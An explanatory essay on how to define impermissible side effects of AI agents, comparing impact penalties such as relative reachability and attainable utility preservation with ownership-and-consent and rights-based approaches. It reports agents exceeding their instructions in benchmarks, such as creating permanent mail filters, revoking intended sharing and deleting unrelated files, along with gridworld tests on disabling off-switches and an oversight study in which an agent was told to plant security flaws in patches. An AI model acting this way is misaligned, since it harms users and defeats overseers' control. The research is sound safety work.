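# Ownership and consent as the basis for defining impermissible side effects of AI agents

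## Side effects, ownership and consent: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as a program that edits files on a computer or a robot that moves objects around a house. In doing almost any task in a real setting, an agent changes more than its instructions mention. A side effect is a change the agent causes that was neither requested nor needed for the task. Many side effects are trivial and some are welcome, but others injure or wrong people who had no part in the task. Designers therefore need a rule for identifying the impermissible ones, but they disagree about what to base it on. One proposal, drawn from law and moral philosophy, is to judge a side effect by who owns the things the agent affected and whether those people consented.

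Current agents already cause the kind of harm that such a rule is meant to prevent. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent completes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data in the process. A user who sees the finished task may never look for the damage. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, records cases in which agents did more than they were asked. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a one-time mailbox clean-up and created more than 23 permanent filters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to lock down sensitive files and revoked public access to a blog draft that someone had shared on purpose.

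### Why an agent ignores what its reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard statement of the problem in machine learning. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the path. Since the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over without making any mistake in its calculations.

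The Markov decision process, the model researchers commonly use for such agents, shows why. It has a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. It also has a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training pushes it towards the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also assumes a do-nothing action, the "noop", which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one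 time step. Designers can use it to ask what would have happened without the agent.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the box and 0 otherwise, the straight path takes five steps, the path around the vase takes seven, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The straight path is worth $0.9^5$, about 0.59, and the detour $0.9^7$, about 0.48. The states include the vase's condition, but the reward doesn't depend on it, so the robot prefers the straight path because it is faster. With any discount factor below 1, saving a single step would be enough. Amodei and colleagues describe this problem when they write that a narrow objective implicitly expresses indifference to the rest of the environment, and that an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. The robot is indifferent to the vase rather than hostile to it, so if the two paths were equally long, it would have no reason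 to prefer either.

A designer can subtract reward when an agent breaks a vase, but this approach works only for the kinds of damage the designer has thought of. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent could also short a socket or damage the walls, and that listing every such harm may not be feasible. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) make the same point in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, where they write that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalizing the many things that could go wrong is hard.

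Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, explain why the list stays incomplete even when designers are careful. Some effects are hard to foresee. Others appear only when a product is used in conditions its makers did not test. For example, one robot vacuum cleaner was found to catch the hair of people lying on the floor only after it went on sale in Asia. Still others depend on what particular users mind, which varies between individuals and cultures. A longer list helps somewhat with effects that are hard to foresee, but very little with differences between users, since no single list suits every household.

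Human workers don't need a list of every side effect to avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the robot with a woman whose contract pays her only for moving boxes. She will read into it an implied term against knocking over the vase. Courts also fill gaps in contracts with unwritten terms, drawing on law and custom. The robot has only the contract itself, so someone has to decide which of the missing norms to supply.

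A ban on all irreversible change would be too strict, because some tasks require it. A robot cook must break eggs to make an omelette, and broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent required to keep its starting state within reach at all times could never make the omelette, however large the reward. In a plainer account of the same work, Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, treats a side effect as a disruption that the agent did not need to cause to reach its objective. Breaking the vase is therefore a side effect, since the robot could have walked around it, while breaking the eggs is not.

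Necessity separates those two cases well, but only if we assume the eggs were the cook's to break. If they belong to a flatmate, breaking them is still necessary for the omelette, but the flatmate has a complaint. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car splashes pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, they class the effect as unavoidable. On their account, how much efficiency to give up to reduce side effects then depends on the user's tolerance, not the pedestrian's.

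Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on others, and add that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They also bring up ownership in discussing how to supervise an agent when it is impractical to ask people often. Their office-cleaning robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that might, such as a stray cellphone.

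### Two vases and what it means to own one

In a slightly richer version of the vase example, a household robot carries boxes past two similar vases. One belongs to the robot's user, who has told the robot to throw it out, and the other belongs to a neighbour, who has told the robot nothing. The user is the robot's principal, the person it acts for. The neighbour is only an affected party, someone whose property the robot's actions may affect.

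When we say that the second vase "belongs to" the neighbour, we say several things at once. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four basic elements of rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry compares to atoms that combine into molecules. A liberty, or privilege, is the absence of a duty. The neighbour may fill the vase with flowers or paint it green because they have no duty not to. A claim corresponds to a duty that someone else has. The neighbour has a claim that everyone else leave the vase alone, so everyone else owes the neighbour a duty to do so. A power is the ability to change such relations. The neighbour can waive the claim for a particular person, abandon the vase, sell it or give it away. An immunity is the absence of such a power in other people. The neighbour has an immunity because nobody else can waive their claim.

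The immunity matters here because no instruction from the user, however worded, can waive a claim that the user does not hold. "Throw it out" works for the first vase because the user has the necessary powers. The instruction uses two of them together, letting the robot handle the vase and giving the vase up. The duties seem to fall on the people who build and use the robot rather than on the robot itself, but designers can still borrow this structure by asking whether the robot's action would violate someone's claim if a person did the same thing.

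Lawyers and philosophers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, a view associated with the jurist Tony Honoré. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), title to a tangible thing typically consists of a liberty to use it, a claim to exclusive possession, a power to license what would otherwise be a trespass, and a power to transfer the title. These rights vary from case to case. The owner of a building in a historic district may be free to run it as a shop or a hotel but not to demolish it, so an agent instructed by the owner to demolish it would still lack permission. Some things, such as a common pasture, have no single owner who could consent for everyone.

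Some theorists want to keep the everyday idea of ownership as a relation between a person and a thing, and they worry that a divisible bundle of rights obscures it. Among those who accept the bundle, many treat the right to exclude others as the most important right in it, while Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how the thing is used. The dispute matters for robots because a robot that nudges the neighbour's vase an inch without damaging it has infringed a right to exclude but hardly disturbed anyone's agenda.

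People have claims against interference with their bodies as well as their belongings. A vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and her claim against that contact did not depend on her owning anything. A boundary crossing is an effect on a person or their property that the person has not consented to.

### Consent and its kinds

In Hohfeld's terms, to consent is to use a power to waive a claim. A neighbour who invites you in for the evening waives the claim that you stay out, and you gain a liberty to enter. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party". In one of Simons's examples, A invites B from a sense of obligation and hopes that B will decline. B comes and is as boring as A feared, but is not trespassing, because A consented.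 Consent is therefore different from preference, and an agent that has correctly worked out what somebody would like does not yet have their permission.

People consent expressly when they say so, sign a form or raise a hand. They can also consent without doing any of these. A patient who turns up for an annual physical is evidently willing to undergo the usual examination, and a board whose members stay silent when the chair asks for objections to next Thursday has agreed to that date. Many writers call this implied or tacit consent. Simons prefers "inferred" because courts use "implied" for several different things.

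One of those things is the mere appearance of consent. In an example that Simons bases on an old American case, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, a ship's passenger tells a friend that she is unwilling to be vaccinated, then joins the line and holds out her arm to the nurse. The nurse is not liable, because the nurse had good reason to think the passenger was willing. But the passenger did not consent, and on Simons's view she has objectively suffered a wrong. This distinction is awkward for AI agents, which have to act on the evidence they have. A reasonable mistake about permission may excuse whoever is responsible for the agent, but the agent still lacks permission.

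Hypothetical consent is weaker still, since it rests on what a person would have agreed to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that it "is no consent at all." Simons disagrees, at least for tort law, and gives the example of a camper who lays a sleeping bag over a shivering companion who has fallen asleep by the fire. The camper must be justified in acting without actual consent and must have no reason to think the companion would have refused. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) accepts appeals to what real people would have agreed to had they been able, as with an unconscious accident victim who needs treatment. But it treats appeals to what fully rational people would accept as arguments that the arrangement is a good one. A robot that moves the neighbour's vase on the assumption that any sensible neighbour would agree is relying on the second kind of appeal,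 and if the neighbour is at home, the robot could have asked.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even express consent is binding only if the person knows the crucial facts, intends to consent, is competent to do so and acts voluntarily, and if what they agree to is acceptable in itself. A user who approves an action that an agent has misdescribed does not meet the first condition.

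Valid consent also has a limited scope of permission, the set of actions and effects that it covers. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists what determines that scope among the open philosophical questions. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of an owner who lets someone stay in a summer home while the owner is away. Perhaps the guest may do whatever the owner meant to allow, or perhaps what the guest may do also depends on convention. The mailbox in *ClawsBench* and the first vase raise the same issue. The user agreed to a clean-up of the mailbox, but the permanent filters went beyond it. "Throw it out" plainly covers taking the vase to the bin, but it is less clear whether it covers smashing the vase across the hall floor.

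### The question the two vases raise

Suppose the robot takes the shortest path and breaks one of the vases. Breaking the user's vase leaves a mess to clean up, but breaking the neighbour's is something the robot's designers should have prevented, even though the two breakages are physically the same. Is the second breakage forbidden because of the size of the change, the missing permission, or the harm?

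Supporters of impact measures judge a side effect by its size. They reduce the agent's reward according to how much its action changes the world or, in the work of Turner and colleagues, the agent's ability to pursue other goals. On the ownership-and-consent view, the second vase is off limits because it is the neighbour's and the neighbour has not agreed, whatever the vase is worth. The remaining position draws on tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. Its test is whether the robot has done the neighbour a harm for which a court could order compensation.

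## The case for measuring impact: relative reachability and attainable utility

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world, which gives the agent a reason to walk around both vases even if nobody has told it who owns them. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a list of forbidden disruptions can be enough for an agent with a narrow job, but they expect such lists to require too much human input in more varied settings. Whitelists of permitted changes have the same drawback, as would a register of owners, since someone would have to compile it for every object in every house and keep it current.

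Supporters of impact measures also have a reason to keep human values out of the formula. The penalty is meant to limit the damage if designers describe their goals wrongly. If it also relied on a description of what people value, one misunderstanding could spoil both the reward and the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers notice what went wrong and rewrite it. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward, the designers can correct the reward at once, but the equipment is still broken. An agent that keeps its options open is better able to pursue the corrected goal, even though nobody knows in advance what that goal will be.

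### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues build the penalty from two choices. The designer picks a baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the actual one, and a deviation measure, which turns the difference into a number. At each time step the agent then receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, and $r$ is the ordinary task reward. The action leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, and $d$ measures how far that state deviates from the baseline for that step, $s'_{t+1}$. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily deviation counts against the task. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty is large enough to make the robot go around the vase but too small to stop the robot cook from making the omelette.

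The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started, and it works well as long as the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show what happens otherwise in a gridworld, a small simulated room divided into squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a departure from the starting state, and agents with this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

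The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world as well, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal.

However, the inaction baseline creates a new problem. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the far end, and the designers reward the robot for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the robot incurs a penalty for it at every later step. In the tests, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

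Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The robot receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and from then on the baseline includes the intact vase.

On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing in that step. Designers therefore use a model of the world to run both states forward with the agent idle and compare the two futures.

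Even then, the penalty fails to prevent some delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore go back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task.

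Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to what it would have been without the robot. The user wants the door closed, since opening it was only a means to the rescue, but putting the vase back would defeat the purpose of the task. Comparing states doesn't distinguish these two actions. Doing nothing is also not always a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the driving agent does nothing, so an agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

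### Relative reachability and the price of a vase

The second choice is how to measure deviation. One option is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. In a gridworld where a box blocked the way, agents with this penalty pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently. The better route also changed the room irreversibly, but it left the box where the agent could still move it.

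Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach. It starts from a definition of reachability:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

In words, $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy needs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The discount $\gamma_r$, which is at most 1, makes distant states count as less reachable. The maximum means that the agent takes the best route available. The penalty is then

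$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is their number. For each state $s$, the formula compares how reachable it is from the baseline with how reachable it is from where the agent has ended up. It ignores gains, adds up the losses and divides by the number of states.

In the hallway with the user's vase and the neighbour's, we can keep the sum short by assuming that the robot can stand in one of two places and that each vase is either whole or broken. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ states. With $\gamma_r$ set to 1, $R$ is 1 for every state the robot can eventually reach and 0 for the rest.

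While both vases are whole, all eight states are reachable. If the robot breaks the user's vase, it loses the four states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is $4/8 = 0.5$. If it breaks the neighbour's vase instead, it loses a different four, and the penalty is again 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses six states, and the penalty is 0.75. The penalty for breaking a vase is the same whoever owns it, because the formula has no term for an owner.

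The sum oddly penalizes a robot only half as much as usual for breaking the neighbour's vase if it has just smashed the user's vase on instruction, because once one vase is broken, breaking the second adds only 0.25.

The user's instruction can affect the robot's choice only through the task reward. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that smashing the unwanted vase at the user's request earns a reward of 1. The reward exceeds the penalty of 0.5, so the robot smashes the vase. It would also smash the neighbour's vase if the user asked, because the reward and penalty would be the same. The penalty therefore protects the neighbour from the robot's carelessness, but not from the user's instructions when the reward for following them is larger.

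The formula also depends on value judgements, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate state. Suppose the designers' model also records whether the neighbour's vase, when whole, has flowers in it, and the robot can add or remove them. There are now twelve states, and the neighbour's vase is whole in eight of them. The penalty for breaking it is $8/12$, about 0.67, while the penalty for breaking the user's vase is still 0.5. Only the detail of the description has changed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state an explicit weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care about some states much more than others. Designers could use such weights to protect the neighbour's vase, but they would then need the information about people that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

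### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats reaching each state as a goal that the agent might have. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) allows any goals at all. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, which the agent does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could still collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

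$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

$R$ is the task reward, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. $\text{Scale}(s)$ is the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that avoids shutdown gains many abilities and loses none, compared with being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

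"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tested agents in five gridworlds, using auxiliary rewards drawn at random, 30 by default. The robot had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase only to put it back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. None of the random goals specified what counts as a side effect, yet five of them were enough. If the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, the agent should have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Breaking things seems to interfere with so many goals that a few chosen at random will usually include one it affects.

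The researchers changed one part of the design at a time to find out which parts mattered. For comparison, they also ran relative reachability and an ordinary learner with no penalty.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
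| AUP without a planning model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalizes only losses. It failed the offsetting test because Turner and colleagues ran it with the inaction baseline, and they note that it passes if reachability is undiscounted. They expect it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses. The table is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of baselines and of counting gains than about which of the two measures is better. Similarly, in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, both measures avoided interference and offsetting once they used the stepwise baseline.

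In the test with the pacing person, a collision removes the person from the grid. AUP agents avoided the collision because, like wedging the crate, it would have changed what they could later do. The behaviour is right, but the reason for it is unrelated to the person's claim against being hit.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

These gridworlds have at most dozens of states. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues admit is impractical for anything much bigger. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game in which patterns of coloured cells grow, die and spread by simple rules and the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like this one.

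Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife the following year. Random goals over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so they let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress its observations into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this arbitrary goal, and then 3.9 million steps learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The task was either to build patterns of grey cells or to remove red ones. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

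They compared AUP with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, run without a penalty. On the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8 percent as many side effects as PPO. On the hardest, in which new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39 percent as many and earned 111 percent of PPO's reward. The other two results were weaker. When the task was to remove red cells, AUP caused about three quarters as many side effects as PPO. On a building task with more green cells, it caused 63 percent as many and earned less reward than PPO.

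A crude penalty on any change from the starting state prevented side effects better than AUP in those two tasks, where little changes by itself, but it also reduced reward more. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned nothing, which is a milder version of the problem in the sushi example. The AUP agent stopped moving altogether when the researchers raised $\lambda$ far enough.

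The agents in the main comparison were also playing on the levels they had trained on. AUP did not refer to green cells, but the score did, because Turner and colleagues had decided that green patterns were the ones worth preserving and that red cells were to be removed. The experiment shows that a penalty with no information about people's preferences can protect something people care about. It could not show that the penalty distinguishes what people mind losing from what they don't, because the test included few cases where it could fail to do so.

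### What became of the idea in larger systems

The basic results on relative reachability and AUP date from 2018 to 2020 and concern small agents trained from scratch. Today's agents are mostly language models that call software tools, and the idea appears in a different form in work on them. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' harmful effects during evaluation, for instance by having a second model simulate the tools so that risky actions do no damage.

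Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to adapting AUP. They list three obstacles to using the original: it requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models acting as overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The system raises $\lambda$ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after each safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles near a target the user chooses.

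In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three candidate patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a smaller model scored each candidate. Without oversight, 55 percent of the chosen patches contained a flaw and 29 percent solved the issue. With a target of 5 percent, flawed patches fell to 5.0 percent, but only 14.3 percent of patches solved the issue, little better than the 12 percent from always choosing the least thorough patch. In a text-based adventure game, setting the target at 15 percent cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward.

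This scales better, but it gives up part of the original case for impact measures, because the penalty now depends on what its designers asked the overseers to value. In the adventure game, the overseers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

Other researchers have made low impact one of several objectives or replaced the general formula with specific rules. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves theorems about an agent with five ranked objectives. A version of AUP ranks fourth, below deferring to humans, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, but above the task. *RLVP* (2026) reports training language-model agents with penalties for breaking particular rules, such as changing something before reading it or repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, violations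 fell to nearly zero while success stayed high. Impact measures were meant to replace such lists of forbidden acts, but the lists seem to work within a known set of tools.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses reversibility to classify tools. It sorts 536 of them into five classes, from those that only read information to those whose effects nobody can undo, such as sending a message to outsiders. Software can then ask for approval before an agent uses a tool in one of the riskier classes. In one test, an agent edits a file, and then a colleague edits it too. Restoring the saved copy returns the file exactly to its starting state but erases the colleague's work. As in the sushi example, returning to the starting state can itself harm someone. Waghmare and Sufi treat permission and reversibility as separate matters and do not offer one as a substitute for the other.

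### Counting other people's options

Reachability and AUP protect the agent's ability to do things. That suits a household robot whose options roughly match its user's, but an agent's options can differ from its user's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to AUP and to the future-tasks method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020.

The idea behind future tasks is that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. If the robot breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for the later tasks it could still complete:

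$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i^*(s)$ measures how quickly the agent could complete it from state $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 once the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before then, where $\gamma$ is the ordinary discount factor. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as the goal of a possible later task, and all these tasks as equally likely.

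In this simple form, the agent again takes the sushi from the diner, because once the dish is eaten, no later task can involve it. The solution is to simulate a second agent that does nothing during the current task, and to reward the real agent only for later tasks that both could complete. In worlds without chance events, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The exact version avoided both interference and side effects in the four gridworlds small enough to run it. An approximate version meant for larger worlds was less reliable. On the hardest puzzle, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

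Designers could account for the neighbour by including tasks the neighbour might set in $F$, and Krakovna and colleagues mention learning $F$ from human feedback. But $V_i^*$ would still measure how well the robot could do those tasks. If the robot put the neighbour's vase on a shelf that only the robot could reach, it could still do them almost as well as before.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this directly by scoring what other parties can still achieve. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) had earlier proposed that an agent estimate another's position by imagining itself in it, as a complement to impact penalties. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues drop the assumption that others want what the agent wants. In their basic version, the agent receives its usual reward until its last step, and at that step it receives

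$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

The agent's own task reward is $r_1$, and $s'$ is the state of the world after the agent acts. $V_j^{(i)}(s')$ is what party $i$ can expect to achieve from $s'$ under one guess about that party's goals and abilities, and $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_i$ set how much each party counts.

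Here, breaking one vase can affect the robot's reward differently from breaking the other. Suppose that the neighbour's prospects are worth 10 with the vase whole and 0 with it broken, and that the user's unwanted vase makes no difference to anyone. Ignoring the discount, and with a caring coefficient of 1 for the neighbour, breaking the neighbour's vase lowers the robot's reward by 10, while breaking the user's leaves it unchanged.

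In one test, two agents share the only key to a workshop. If the first gives no weight to the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the second's by 90, so even a small weight, a caring coefficient just above 1/90, is enough to make the first agent return it. A penalty on the first agent's own lost options would not discourage it from keeping the key, since it can still enter the workshop with the key in its pocket.

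Another example resembles trespass. An agent can save time by cutting through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone does so. The agent cuts through if its coefficient for the owner is 0 and goes around if it is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent also spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to go around too.

In this example, the garden's owner is protected because they would lose 20 points, not because they own the garden. If they would lose only a fraction of a point, people would walk across the lawn, and someone who hated seeing strangers on a public pavement could cause the same detour. Permission doesn't count separately either. If the owner reluctantly allows the crossing, the 20 points still count against it, and if the owner forbids it but wouldn't really mind, almost nothing counts against it.

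Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that penalizes making others worse off but gives no credit for making them better off. They acknowledge that an agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. For example, it could break a neighbour's vase and then do them an equally valuable favour that they never asked for.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how to estimate realistically what other people can achieve, and how to compare different people's gains and losses when they are on different scales. Whoever sets the coefficients decides how much the neighbour counts, and a large enough gain to the user can outweigh any finite coefficient. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* instead first limits the agent to actions that are acceptable for the recipient, then uses other objectives only to choose among those actions.

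## The case for ownership and consent as the line

People who judge side effects by ownership and consent also first limit what the agent may do, then let it pursue its other objectives within that limit. A self-described beginner on an internet forum about AI put the idea plainly, asking what was wrong with a rule like "don't do things to people or their property without their permission". The beginner accepted that some people would consider this a poor use of AI. Others replied that "property" is hard to define, that people can permit things they don't want, and that every action affects somebody, if only by using a little electricity.

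Another forum writer wanted an AI to refuse to use or alter anything it did not own, and predicted that "we should be safe no matter what its values or desires are". A household robot could hardly work under that rule, because almost everything it touches belongs to someone else. If the rule required only the owner's permission, the robot could carry the user's boxes without owning them.

The fuller arguments come from moral philosophy, information theory, AI safety and law, and they turn out to support somewhat different rules.

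### Rights as limits on action

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people have rights that nobody may violate, even for a very good end. He called these rights side constraints because they limit how anyone may pursue a goal and are not themselves goals to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a case in which W is about to kill three people and A can prevent it only by killing B. If A's goal were to minimize killings, A ought to kill B. On Nozick's view, A may not, because B's right limits what A may do, whatever W does.

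A designer could build either idea into a robot. Let $V(a)$ be how well an action $a$ serves the robot's task. The two rules are then

$$\text{Minimize violations:}\quad \max_a\ V(a) - \lambda N(a)$$

$$\text{Side constraint:}\quad \max_a\ V(a)\ \text{ subject to }\ n(a) = 0$$

Here $N(a)$ counts all the violations that will happen if the robot does $a$, whoever commits them, while $n(a)$ counts only the robot's own. Suppose another machine is about to smash three of the neighbour's vases, and the robot can stop it only by toppling a vase that belongs to someone else. Under the first rule, a robot with a large enough $\lambda$ topples the vase, since one violation is fewer than three. The second rule forbids this. It also has no weight $\lambda$, so no reward is large enough to make the robot commit a violation. With the reachability penalty, a reward of 1 was enough to make the robot smash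 the neighbour's vase at the user's request.

Side constraints also have the practical advantage that they rarely conflict with one another. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. The sheriff may not kill, and may save the others by permissible means but doesn't have to, so no two requirements conflict. An agent under prohibitions of this kind can usually comply by doing nothing, except in cases like the car on the winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash.

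Nozick's argument for side constraints starts from the sacrifices people make in their own lives. Someone may sensibly put up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. Nozick replied that society is only different people, each with one life, so no social entity suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. He concluded that sacrificing one person for the others uses that person.

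This reasoning has two gaps, according to the Stanford entry. Utilitarians need not believe in a social entity to hold that it is rational to reduce costs wherever they fall. And even if one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss, it doesn't follow that imposing the loss wrongs anyone. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick left open whether rights give way when nothing else would avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

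Later in the book, Nozick allows some boundary crossings without consent if the person responsible compensates the victim. In legal terms, he moves from a property rule, which forbids taking an entitlement without the holder's consent, to a liability rule, which allows it in exchange for compensation. Under a liability rule, the robot may break the neighbour's vase as long as someone pays for it. Nozick returns to a property rule when he discusses ownership, which he describes as the right to decide what happens to a thing.

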